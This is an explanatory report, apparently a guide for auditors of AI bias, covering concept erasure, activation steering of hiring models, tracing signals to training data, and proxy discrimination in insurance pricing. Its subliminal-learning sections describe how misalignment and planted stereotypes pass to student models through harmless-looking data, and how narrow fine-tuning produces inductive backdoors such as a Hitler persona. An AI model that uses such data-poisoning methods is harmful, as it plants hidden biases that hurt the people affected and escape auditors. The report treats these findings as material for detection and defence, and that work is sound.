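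After erasure, a nonlinear probe could still recover sex almost fully from RAD-DINO. Erasure still reduced the underdiagnosis gaps for younger patients in both models, but it lowered diagnostic AUC by 0.01 to 0.02. In BiomedCLIP, however, the gap for patients aged 80 and over went from −0.027 to +0.035. The classifier had missed disease less often in these patients than in those aged 60 to 80, and after erasure it missed disease more often in them. The gap between Black and white patients in BiomedCLIP fell from 0.095 to 0.044, but the confidence interval for that change included zero.

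These age results seem to conflict with the Kim study, where removing age, heart failure and an irregular heartbeat did not narrow the age gaps. This may be because the two studies measured different gaps. Suppose a classifier lowers every young patient's score by 0.1. Young patients stay in the same order, so the AUC within their group doesn't change. But if an ill patient's score falls from 0.55 to 0.45, it drops below a cutoff of 0.5, and the classifier labels that patient healthy. Linear erasure can remove this kind of shift, which would reduce an underdiagnosis gap but not a gap in AUC.

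The result for under-40s in BiomedCLIP is encouraging but comes from only three training runs. A gap can also shrink because the comparison group does worse, so an auditor needs each group's error rates to tell whether younger patients benefited.

Membership inference means working out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. To measure it, Askari and Golnari trained 200 classifiers, each on a random half of the patients, and compared each patient's scores from classifiers trained on that patient's data with scores from the rest. Erasing demographics did not make membership harder to infer, so it is not a substitute for protecting the privacy of people in the training data. Simpler training helped. With RAD-DINO, a nonlinear classifier trained for 30 passes through the data had a membership AUC of 0.907. Training it for five passes, or using a linear classifier,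 lowered this to 0.694 with similar diagnostic performance.

### Correcting a language model's hiring decisions

The gaps in interview rates that Karvonen and Marks found depended on realistic details in their prompts. With simple prompts and an instruction not to discriminate, the models showed little bias. Under the same instructions, adding Meta's name, location and published description of its culture raised one model's gap in favour of Black candidates from 2 points to 11. Deleting the description's references to diversity made little difference to the gaps in the commercial models.

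Karvonen and Marks then corrected four openly available models by changing their activations. They found directions for race and sex by comparing average activations on invented decision prompts about people from different groups. While the models assessed real résumés, the researchers moved the activations at every layer and for every token to the midpoint along each direction, as in the two-activation example. This reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all.

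The correction also worked on résumés that had no names and suggested race only through an alumni group. Without the correction, models favoured applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The race direction came from prompts that didn't involve these colleges, so the correction's success suggests that the models were responding at least partly to race and not just to the colleges' reputations.

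The side effects varied by model. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B but by 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. In early trials, setting the activations along each direction to zero instead of the midpoint left some models unable to give valid answers.

Later work supports parts of this but doesn't repeat the whole experiment. Arcuschin and colleagues ran an automated search on the same résumés and found preferences in the same directions. Fuentes and Mueller used a modified version of the hiring task, but their smaller models showed no significant gap in hiring rates, so they could not test the correction. Karvonen and Marks cite earlier work in which a similar intervention roughly halved racial bias in two small models but worked poorly on differently worded prompts.

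In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tested removing identity information inside the model, using film recommendations. Implicit personalisation is when a model adapts its answers to indirect cues about a user's identity, such as a mention of Kwanzaa or playground games. The researchers wrote matched conversations with and without such cues and compared five models' recommendations. Cues associated with Black users and with children changed the recommendations of all five models, while cues associated with white users had no significant effect on any of them.

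Larger changes in a model's activations often came with larger changes in its recommendations, with a correlation of up to 0.87. This alone is weak evidence that the model inferred an identity, because a more distinctive conversation would probably change both. For example, a model might recommend a film about Kwanzaa simply because the user mentioned the holiday.

In conversations with cues to both race and age, removing the race direction from Qwen3-8B lowered the share of recommended films associated with the race the cues suggested by 12.8 percentage points, while removing a random direction changed it by only 0.1 points. Removal was generally more effective than telling the model to ignore demographics, which sometimes made the recommendations more stereotyped.

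However, Yan and colleagues obtained the 12.8-point drop at a strength of 5. A strength of 1 removes the part of the activations along the direction, while a strength of 5 reverses that part and makes it four times as large. The drop shows that the direction affects the recommendations, but it came from pushing the activations strongly the other way rather than making them neutral.

Removing one attribute can also affect another. In Qwen3-8B, recommendations of race-related and age-related films fell together, but in Mistral 7B, removing the gender direction reduced recommendations of gender-related films by 16.9 points and left those of race-related films almost unchanged. Yan and colleagues also caution that some adaptation is useful. A model that ignores signs that the user is a child may recommend unsuitable films.

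### When removal does harm

Erasure can make a model less accurate or less fair when the attribute is associated with the correct answer. Suppose that 30% of group A and 10% of group B are ill, and that a linear score averages 1 for ill patients and 0 for healthy ones in both groups. The average score is then 0.3 in group A and 0.1 in group B, and erasure forces these averages to be equal. If it does this by lowering every score in group A by 0.2, ill patients average 0.8 in group A but still average 1 in group B. The model is then more likely to miss illness in group A, where illness is more common.

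A general proof by He and colleagues shows that when the attribute is associated with the diagnosis, a linear score can't have all three of these properties: equal averages across groups, equal averages across groups among patients with the same diagnosis, and different averages for ill and healthy patients. Parikh and colleagues' results on the Dutch benchmark show the same tension.

They tested the drawbacks of hiding an attribute on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat one. A tube is not a protected attribute, but it reveals a patient's medical history. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. They compared ordinary LEACE with a version that equalizes the averages separately among patients with and without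 a collapsed lung, which preserves any difference that the diagnosis explains.

| AUC | No erasure | LEACE | LEACE within diagnosis groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung, nonlinear classifier | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Detecting a tube among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

Some of the accuracy lost to erasure was arguably not useful, because a classifier that looks for tubes does well on patients whom doctors have already treated but doesn't help anyone who still needs a diagnosis. This explains only part of the loss. When He and colleagues left out all images with a tube, LEACE still lowered the linear classifier's AUC from 0.886 to 0.808, while the version that works within diagnosis groups lowered it only to 0.854.

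That version is a better answer to the objection, because it kept most of the accuracy and hid the tube about as well as ordinary LEACE, though neither hid it well from nonlinear predictors. The advantage depends on a strong association. In photographs of celebrities, the average improvement across 85 pairs of attributes, most of them weakly associated, was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

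Erasing within diagnosis groups also requires enough patients of each kind, and it doesn't correct any bias in the recorded diagnoses. The argument against ordinary erasure is much weaker when the attribute has little association with the correct answer, because the group averages then hardly have to change.

### Retesting after removal

An auditor shouldn't accept a removal because one linear probe has stopped working. After LEACE, a linear probe scores exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, whatever remains for other predictors to find. A fuller retest has these steps:

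1. Train new linear and nonlinear probes on the altered activations, and test them on people whose data played no part in fitting the eraser.
2. Repeat the probes separately for each correct answer, such as ill and healthy. In the chest-tube study, the overall AUC for a tube after LEACE was 0.804, less than the 0.886 available from the diagnosis alone. That looked safe, but a tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.
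3. Remove a random direction of similar size and compare the effects on the decisions.
4. Rerun the paired-input tests with realistic prompts, and include cues that played no part in finding the direction. If the direction came from names, test colleges and dialect too.
5. Recalculate the error rates for every group at the cutoff the organisation will use. Include groups that were doing well before, since erasure reversed the gap for the oldest patients in BiomedCLIP.
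6. Measure performance on the main task, overall and within each group, and check any other abilities the organisation depends on.
7. Test separately for other protected attributes and for membership inference.
8. Repeat the retest after any further training, because training changes the activations and the old direction may no longer separate the groups.

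## Tracing an unexpected signal to the training data

Removing an attribute from a model's activations corrects only that model. If the model learned to rely on the attribute from its training data, the next model trained on that data may too, so an auditor may want to find the data responsible.

Sometimes an auditor can find the source of a signal by reading the training data. In the invented example of the firm that had hired women at half the rate of men, an auditor could count the past decisions and see why a program would mark down the word "women's". But reading can fail if the data carry a trait in patterns unrelated to their meaning, if the model has worked out a fact that no single document states, or if the model is repeating a text that the auditor can't find.

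### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train one language model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. They usually filter the outputs first to remove anything the student shouldn't learn. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that this filtering can fail. They told a teacher to love owls, asked it to continue lists of numbers, and kept only the answers that matched a strict format. They then trained the original model further (fine-tuned it) on those numbers. The student's preference for owls rose substantially, even though the fine-tuning data contained no mention of owls.

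The journal *Nature* published the work in April 2026. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that students of a GPT-4.1 teacher named its favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher with no favourite. Computer code also carried preferences. Some teachers were misaligned, meaning they tended to give harmful answers. Their students became misaligned too, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

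This is subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through training data whose meaning is unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues tried to find the traits in the data by reading many examples, asking language models to classify them, and placing them in a model's prompt to see if it picked up the trait. None of these methods worked reliably.

A model can also pass on a trait by paraphrasing ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models learned from faithful paraphrases written by a teacher model that preferred dolphins. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the texts had nothing to do with dolphins, and by 18.1 points when the texts contradicted the teacher's preference.

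### Why the models usually need the same base

A teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed its preferences to students based on the same model but not to students based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could pass preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same saved weights. This suggests that the numbers held no meaningful message about owls, since any capable model should have been able to learn from one.

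Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. If a student and a teacher start from the same weights, one small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's only because the teacher's weights have shifted, so learning to imitate them tends to shift the student's weights in the same direction.

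Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, give a formula for when a step brings the student closer:

change in squared distance to the teacher = |*δ*|² − 2*ε*(*δ* · *d*)

Here *δ* is the student's step, *d* is the direction in which the teacher shifted, and *ε* is how far the teacher shifted. The product *δ* · *d* is the part of the student's step that lies along *d*.

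Suppose a model has only two weights, and the teacher moved 1 unit along the first when it acquired its trait. A student takes a step of 0.1 along the first weight and 0.3 along the second. The formula gives 0.01 + 0.09 − 0.20 = −0.10, so the student is now closer to the teacher, even though most of its step went in an unrelated direction. The theorem covers only small steps because a longer step in the same direction can take the student further away. For example, a step five times as long gives 0.25 + 2.25 − 1.00 = 1.50.

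In a model with different starting weights, the weight in the same position has a different function, so a shift that makes one model prefer owls doesn't have that effect in the other. However, the theorem doesn't strictly cover the owl experiment, because that teacher got its preference from a prompt and its weights never changed.

### How reliable the effect is

Later studies found that subliminal learning is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied open models fine-tuned with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the original weights. The effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

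The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. In one test, Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The student named the wolf 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. An auditor should therefore test with the organisation's own system prompt, because a trait may not appear under a different one.

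The evidence doesn't establish that the whole phenomenon is an artefact of LoRA. OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether the GPT-4.1 results have the same cause. But transfer is clearly not automatic, since Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, found meaningful transfer from prompted teachers in only one of four models.

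A student may also acquire a different trait from the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers preferences such as a favourite colour, city or animal, then measured how much training raised the student's probability of giving each of 30 possible answers. In 75.3% of 900 cases, another answer gained more than the one the teacher preferred. For example, a student whose teacher preferred emerald could shift more towards "green" than "emerald". The teacher's preferred answer gained most in the other 24.7%, far more than the 3.3% expected by chance, and the other answers that gained were often similar to it. So an auditor who knows a teacher has a particular bias should test the student for related biases too.

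### Whether demographic bias can pass this way

In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed that a teacher model can pass a stereotype to a student model through text that doesn't refer to the stereotyped group, at least when someone sets out to do it. They gave teacher models stereotypes about Muslims, Black people, men and poor people, and had them write stories, code and maths solutions. They then removed any text that referred to the group, even indirectly, and fine-tuned student models on the rest.

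They tested the students on BBQ, a set of questions about people. In the questions they used, such as who probably planted a bomb, the text never gives enough information and the right answer is always "unknown". The bias score, which has a maximum of 100, multiplies how strongly a model's other answers favour the stereotype by the share of questions where it fails to answer "unknown". These are the average increases over the four stereotypes:

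| Student | After training on stories | After training on code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.2 | 15.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 19.5 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 16.4 | 5.5 |

The table somewhat overstates the effect, because Cho and colleagues used the highest score each student reached during training. With training fixed at three passes through the stories, the average increase for Llama was 21.6.

A student can also score worse just by answering "unknown" less often, without having a stronger stereotype. That doesn't explain the whole increase, because the bias was specific to the target group. In Llama, the score for Muslims rose by 31.7 points while the average for other religious groups fell by 3.0.

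Maths solutions passed on almost nothing, perhaps because they leave a writer few choices. Transfer was also weaker between model families. Mistral's average score rose by 19.3 points with data from a Mistral teacher but by only 6.6 with data from a Llama teacher. Some transfer still occurred between families, which might mean that the filters missed hints in the stories that any model could learn from.

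The main experiment also used teachers whose safety training had been weakened. Data from an ordinary teacher lowered the students' bias scores by 3.4 to 7.9 points. The study therefore shows that an attacker could pass on a demographic bias through harmless-looking data, but not that developers are doing so by accident.

The evidence for images is less direct. Hatami and colleagues trained teacher models to prefer pictures of particular animals, or computer-generated faces with features such as beards or headwear. They then trained student models on numbers the teachers wrote while counting coloured shapes. The students picked up both kinds of preference, with shifts of up to about 10 percentage points for animals. Beards are a proxy for sex, but the researchers did not test for a preference for men or for any racial group.

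### Screening for a hidden trait

An auditor who suspects a particular stereotype can test whether a model assigns the training data a higher probability when told to believe that stereotype. Cho and colleagues compared that increase with the increases from 20 neutral sentences of the same form. Their test flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. It flagged all six datasets with the religious stereotype but only one of six with the gender stereotype, so passing the test is weak evidence that a dataset is unbiased.

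*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require the auditor to guess the trait. It needs several datasets on different tasks, all generated by the same teacher model. The auditor fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each dataset and records how its weights change. The useful skills differ from task to task, but the teacher's trait should cause much the same change every time. To find the most consistent change, the method in effect divides the average change in each direction by its variance.

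Suppose three datasets change a model by 9, 1 and 5 units in the direction of coding skill, and by 1.1, 1.1 and 0.8 in the direction of a hidden trait. The averages are 5 and 1, so the average change mostly reflects coding. The variances are 10.67 and 0.02. Dividing each average by its variance gives about 0.5 for coding and 50 for the trait, so the trait now dominates.

Egan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 7B with animal preferences and ten tasks, including lists of names and summaries of news stories. When they subtracted the direction they had found, the model lost the preference and its performance changed little. Pushing the model far along the direction revealed the trait, because the model then mentioned the animal even when asked about something else, such as the capital of France.

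The method always returns some direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so the auditor has to check what the direction does. The method could also miss a bias that the teacher shows only in some tasks, such as when it writes about jobs but not when it writes code. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for demographic bias.

### Facts inferred from scattered hints

A model can also learn a fact that its training documents imply only when taken together. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about five cities under code names such as "City 50337". Each statement gave only the distance or direction between one of these cities and a known city at least 2,000 km away. When asked which city a code name stood for, the model was right 56% of the time. A model that had learned the five cities but not which was which would have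 been right 20% of the time.

One distance narrows the location to a circle on the globe. A second distance gives another circle, which usually crosses the first at two points, and a third distance shows which point is right. Nobody reading one statement could tell that City 50337 was Paris, and searching the data for "City 50337 is Paris" would find nothing.

The model could not identify the cities when the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in its prompt instead of training it on them. This suggests that it worked out the locations during training and did not simply recall the distances when asked.

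In another experiment, each document reported a single toss of a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Treutlein and colleagues calculated that telling the two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses. The models were poor at stating the exact probability, but their answers showed which coin they had trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all eight for GPT-4.

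The same could happen with protected attributes. Suppose a lender deletes every statement about which ethnic groups live in which districts. The remaining documents may still mention a district's shops, festivals and places of worship, and a model could combine these into a proxy for ethnicity. Treutlein and colleagues thought that models of the time were unlikely to make such complex inferences, but those models are now old.

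Later studies found that models can also infer a whole outlook from narrow data. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples of outdated bird names, and it began to behave as if it were the 19th century. For example, it answered that the United States has 38 states. They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless biographical details that matched Adolf Hitler, such as a liking for Wagner. No single detail identified him, but the model adopted a Hitler persona.

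In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 factually defensible, right-leaning answers to economics questions. An auditor reading those answers would have found only economics, but the fine-tuning also affected the model's views about race. When asked what it thought about Black people, the model attributed remaining disparities mainly to skills and preferences rather than discrimination.

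The researchers also trained models on left-leaning and balanced answers to the same questions, which helps separate the effect of the slant from that of the topic. On most other subjects, the models' answers moved in the direction of their training data. The right-leaning model's score for extreme answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on questions designed to elicit hard-right views, but it also rose from 0.11 to 0.31 on questions designed to elicit hard-left ones. Some of the change may therefore reflect a general willingness to give extreme answers.

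In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one model to favour sports teams from the American South and another to favour teams from coastal states, expecting the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both models' political answers changed, but in similar ways and with no clear political lean. The models may have learned to state opinions, or become less coherent. Without the coastal model for comparison, an auditor might have wrongly attributed the first model's changes to its training on Southern teams.

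Models also have a limited ability to combine facts. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) studied models that had memorised who a person's closest friend was and when that friend was born. Answering without writing out intermediate steps, the models couldn't give the birth date of the person's closest friend unless their original training had included similar combined facts about the same people. A reasoning model that can write down the friend's name first may do better.

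### Memorised text

Suppose an AI hiring assistant mentions an applicant's illness that isn't in the résumé. The assistant may have inferred it from a gap in employment, or it may be repeating a news story from its original training data. An auditor who reads only the employer's fine-tuning data won't find that story.

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) measured how often models repeat existing text when given ordinary requests, such as writing a tutorial or a film review. They calculated the share of each answer made up of strings of at least 50 characters that appear word for word on the web. The average ranged from about 7% for Gemini models to over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. Explanatory writing overlapped with web text at least three times as much as creative writing did.

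Most matches were short. About 2.5% of answers contained a matching string of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000 characters. Asking for more creative writing reduced the average overlap but didn't prevent occasional long copies.

Some overlap is common phrasing, so Aerni and colleagues also examined texts that people had written for similar tasks. More than half of those texts had no 50-character match. Models' news articles overlapped with the web almost twice as much when they described events from before the model's training data ended as when they described later events, which suggests that memorization contributes to the overlap.

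These rates come from models released in 2024. They count any matching text, from stock phrases to copied articles, so they don't measure how often models disclose personal data. The newer figures from Cooper and colleagues come from prompts that supplied the start of each passage, so they don't measure what happens in ordinary use.

Personal data need a separate test. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) distinguishes between whether a model can complete a private detail from the text that preceded it in training, recall it from an associated cue, such as the person's name, or produce it with no hint about the person. The paper argues for controlling the cues in the prompt. For example, a model that knows a company's email address format can construct an employee's address from the employee's name without having memorised the address.

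In the hiring example, the auditor could replace the applicant's name with an invented one that suggests the same sex and ethnicity, and remove any other details that identify the applicant. If the assistant still mentions the illness, it probably inferred the illness from the rest of the résumé. If it no longer does, it was more likely recalling information about the applicant from its training data.

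### Comparing the tracing tools

An auditor with access to the training data has four main ways to look for the source of a signal.

| Tool | What it needs | What it costs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without suspect data | The data, the training method and a suspect | A training run for each test | A signal that several sources each teach |
| Influence estimates | The data and the model's weights | A calculation for every training example | A weak signal spread over many examples |
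| Text search | A searchable copy of the data | Storage and indexing, then little for each search | Anything the data don't state in matching words |
| Dataset documentation | The developer's records | Little for the auditor, but staff time for the developer | Anything nobody recorded |

Retraining gives the most direct evidence. If a model stops penalising a group when the developer retrains it without one source, that source contributed to the penalty. The developer should replace the missing data with the same amount of neutral data, so that the test doesn't also measure the effect of having less data. It should also repeat the training several times, because results vary between runs.

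The test can still mislead if more than one part of the training data can produce the signal. Suppose either of two archives of old hiring decisions is enough to make a model learn the same penalty of 5 percentage points. Removing one archive leaves the penalty at 5 points, so an auditor who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither caused it. The auditor would have to remove both to eliminate the penalty.

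Retraining takes little compute for a small fine-tuning dataset like the 200 economics answers, but for a large model's original training data, each test could take as much compute as training the model did. An auditor may be able to test a smaller model instead. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that, for a given pair of subjects, the relationship between how well a model learns a behaviour in one and how far the behaviour spreads to the other is about the same across model families and sizes. The study found this for the behaviours it tested, when researchers trained all the weights, so an auditor would still have to check whether it holds for the bias in question.

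Influence estimates approximate how much each training example contributed to an output, without retraining the model. The approximation that Hatami and colleagues use to explain subliminal learning illustrates this. For each weight, the auditor estimates how much a training example changed it and how sensitive the output is to it, multiplies the two, and then adds up the products across all the weights. For instance, if an example raised one weight by 0.01, and raising that weight by 1 would raise the probability of a rejection by 0.5, the example contributed about 0.005, or half a percentage point, through that weight.

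This works best when a few examples have a large effect. In the wolf experiment, 10,000 lists of numbers raised the preference from 8.9% to 50.4%. If every list contributed equally, each added about 0.004 percentage points, so no single list would stand out. Averages over a whole dataset may be more useful. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) examined data from teachers whose activations the researchers had steered, and found a detectable correlation between a teacher's hidden bias and the average weight changes that training on its data would produce.

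Influence estimates are approximate, so an auditor can use them to choose suspects and then retrain without those examples to confirm the result.

Text search is the best tool for tracing memorised text because it can find the exact passage. It would also have found the word "women's" in Amazon's résumés. It can't find a signal that the data never states in words, such as a preference for owls transmitted through a list of numbers, or the identity of a city implied by a list of distances.

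Documentation can narrow the search before anyone runs a calculation. For subliminal learning, the most useful record is which model wrote the data and which base model that model was built from. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests tracking where data came from and testing the model that generated them, because inspecting the content isn't enough. But records are often incomplete. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) notes that web-based training data contain millions of pieces of personal information, and that many datasets don't document it.

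### When the developer does not disclose the data

An auditor who doesn't have the training data can't search it, calculate how much each example influenced the output, or retrain the model without part of it, but can still find some evidence. Aerni and colleagues didn't have the training data for any model they tested, so they searched 10 terabytes of public web text from before March 2022. A match shows that the text existed before the model produced it, but not which copy the model learned from. The lack of a match is only weak evidence that the text wasn't in the training data, because the developer may have used newer or private sources.

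Comparing versions of a model can narrow down which stage of training introduced the signal. If an auditor runs the same paired-input test on a base model and its fine-tuned version, and only the fine-tuned version penalises a group, the fine-tuning probably caused the penalty. This doesn't identify the content responsible because, as Terry's result shows, almost any fine-tuning on opinions might have had a similar effect.

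The organisation that uses the model may also hold some of the training data. An employer that supplied its own hiring records can let the auditor examine them and fine-tune an open model on them. If the open model learns the same penalty, the records are a plausible source. If it doesn't, they could still be the source, because the vendor's model may have learned differently from them.

A developer that won't release its training data can run tests itself and share the results. The auditor could ask it to search the data for a particular passage, or to retrain a small model without one source. The developer could also say whether another model (the "teacher") wrote any of the data, and whether the two models share a base model. If they do, the auditor can test the teacher for the same bias.

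## Deciding whether reliance on a proxy is justified or lawful

Suppose a paired-input test shows that a car insurer's model sets a higher price when an applicant's address changes and everything else stays the same. This doesn't settle whether the insurer should stop using addresses. The address may predict claims because city streets cause more accidents whoever drives on them, because it is a proxy for the driver's ethnicity, or for both reasons.

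### Splitting a feature's effect

In an invented example, an insurer covers two groups of drivers of the same size. In group 1, 80% live in the city, compared with 20% in group 2. Each driver costs the insurer €400 a year on average, plus €100 for living in the city and €200 for belonging to group 1. The insurer's model knows the address but not the group, so it charges the average cost at each address:

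| | Cost, group 1 | Cost, group 2 | Price charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | €700 | €500 | €660 |
| Country | €600 | €400 | €440 |

City drivers pay €220 more, but living in the city adds only €100 to costs. The other €120 arises because a city address raises the chance that a driver belongs to group 1 from 20% to 80%. Group 1 costs €200 more, so the model in effect adds 0.6 × €200 to a city driver's price.

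If group membership made no difference to costs, the price gap would be €100. If living in the city made no difference, the gap would be €120. A paired-input test would show that the price depends on the address in all three cases, so it can't distinguish between them.

The insurer can remove the €120 by calculating every price as if the driver had a 50% chance of belonging to each group. The city price is then €600 and the country price €500, which leaves only the €100 that living in the city adds. Group 1 still pays more on average, €580 against €520, because more of its members live in the city. Under the original prices, the averages were €616 and €484.

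The calculation requires a separate cost for each group, so the insurer has to know which group at least some drivers belong to before it can stop using group membership.

### Measuring proxy discrimination in insurance prices

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, turned this reasoning into a score for a whole set of prices:

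PD(*π*) = min E[(*π*(*X*) − *c* − Σ *v*(*d*) *μ*(*X*, *d*))²] ÷ Var(*π*(*X*))

Here *X* is what the insurer may use about a customer, *π*(*X*) is the price, and *μ*(*X*, *d*) is the expected cost of a customer with those facts who belongs to group *d*. The constant *c* and the weights *v*(*d*) are the same for every customer, and the weights are non-negative and add up to at most 1. Any price of the form *c* + Σ *v*(*d*) *μ*(*X*, *d*), summed over the groups, counts as free of proxy discrimination because the weight on each group doesn't depend on the customer's details. The formula takes the squared difference between the real prices and the closest prices of this form, then divides it by the variance of the real prices.

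In the example, the closest price is €600 in the city and €500 in the country. The real prices differ from these by €60 and from their own average by €110, so the score is 60² ÷ 110², or about 0.30. The score ranges from 0, which means no proxy discrimination, to 1. Lindholm and colleagues applied their methods to a real car insurance dataset, with ethnicity as the protected attribute, and found substantial effects for one ethnic group.

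Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, split each feature's effect into a direct part and a proxy part that add up to the total, like the €100 and €120 above. In one car insurance dataset, women's expected claims were about 33% lower than those of otherwise similar men. Age predicted sex better than any other feature but still revealed little about it, so its proxy effect on prices was small. In a second dataset, changing one of a customer's characteristics typically moved the predicted claim rate by 9.6% of the average directly and by 0.24% as a proxy for sex.

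The second dataset also shows that a proxy effect can narrow the price gap between men and women. One category was more common among women and was associated with fewer claims, while being a woman was associated with slightly more claims. The proxy effect therefore partly offset the direct effect, and removing it would have widened the gap.

Some American regulators use related tests. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes Colorado's approach for insurers, which includes regressing the outcome on traditional underwriting factors, newer kinds of data, and race or ethnicity. If adding race changes the estimated effect of a feature, some of that effect came through race. In the example, the estimated effect of a city address would fall from €220 to €100 after adding the group to the regression. New York's financial regulator requires insurers to show that the characteristics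 they use don't serve as proxies that may lead to unlawful discrimination.

The most serious objection to the insurance measure is that it doesn't test whether the permitted facts should be permitted. The prices of €600 and €500 score 0 even if group 1 lives in the city because landlords elsewhere refused to rent to its members. Lindholm and colleagues accept that prices can differ between groups without proxy discrimination, and they measure that difference separately. An insurer could also argue that its business is to charge for risk and that living in the city raises costs. But the score doesn't measure whether it is fair to charge people for a risk that past discrimination imposed on them.

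The score can also rise for reasons unrelated to group membership. For example, if group membership didn't affect costs but the insurer charged everyone double their expected cost, the score would be 0.25, because the formula's weights can't add up to more than 1. An auditor should therefore check whether a high score comes from proxying or from prices that exaggerate a permitted factor.

### How much reliance the evidence supports

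An insurer fits its model to past claims, so the model relies on each feature roughly as much as that feature helps predict claims. A general-purpose language model that ranks patients or applicants may never have been trained on outcomes for that task. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tests whether such models give proxies as much weight as the evidence supports.

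Wu and Xiao asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.7-max and GPT-5.6 Terra to choose which of two simulated patients to treat first. In the main test, each patient had eight fields that determined medical risk and four proxies whose values varied with a hidden group. Wu and Xiao set how much the proxies added to the risk. They then replaced one patient's proxy values with those the patient would have had in the other group, and measured the change in the model's chance of choosing that patient. For comparison, they fitted a simple statistical model, a Bayesian linear regression, to the same 80 labelled examples the language models saw.

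When the proxies predicted nothing, the regression's average reliance on them was zero, but they still shifted the language models' choices by 21 to 29 percentage points. As Wu and Xiao made the proxies more predictive, the regression's reliance rose to 23 points. For every 10-point rise in the regression's reliance, the language models' reliance rose by only about half a point on average, although a repeated measurement of GPT-5.6 Terra gave 2.8 points.

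DeepSeek's reliance on the proxies was 24 points when they were useless and 21 points when they were useful. The regression's reliance in the second case was 23 points, so DeepSeek's was about right, but only because the proxies had become useful. An auditor who measured only whether decisions changed would have found nearly the same effect in both cases.

The models could also rely on proxies too little. In a version without labelled examples, Wu and Xiao gave predictive proxies neighbourhood and occupational names instead of biomarker names. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then relied on them 9.6 to 12.1 points less than the true rule warranted. Training may have made the model cautious about social information, but the names also changed what the numbers appeared to mean. For example, a high "community health index" suggests that a patient needs less help, but in the prompt, higher values meant greater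 severity.

Part of the excess came from how the fields looked. Wu and Xiao showed the same useless proxy values either as "level 1" to "level 4" or as arbitrary two-letter codes:

| Model | Reliance with ordered levels | Reliance with arbitrary codes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 26.8 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.1 | 4.6 |

The difference for DeepSeek could be due to chance. An auditor can run the same check with little effort on any ordered field that varies between groups, such as an income band or a neighbourhood deprivation score.

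Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy did not reveal its reliance on the proxies. It ranked 27.3% and 25.8% of pairs wrongly in two versions of the task, but its reliance was +10.1 points in one version and −8.1 in the other.

Wu and Xiao also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on records of diabetes patients from American hospitals, using the patient's insurer and source of admission as proxies for race. When neither proxy affected the outcome rule, changing them moved the model's choices by only 0.2 points. When they made Medicaid a real predictor, switching a patient from private insurance to Medicaid moved the choices by 40.3 points, though it should have moved them by 10.4.

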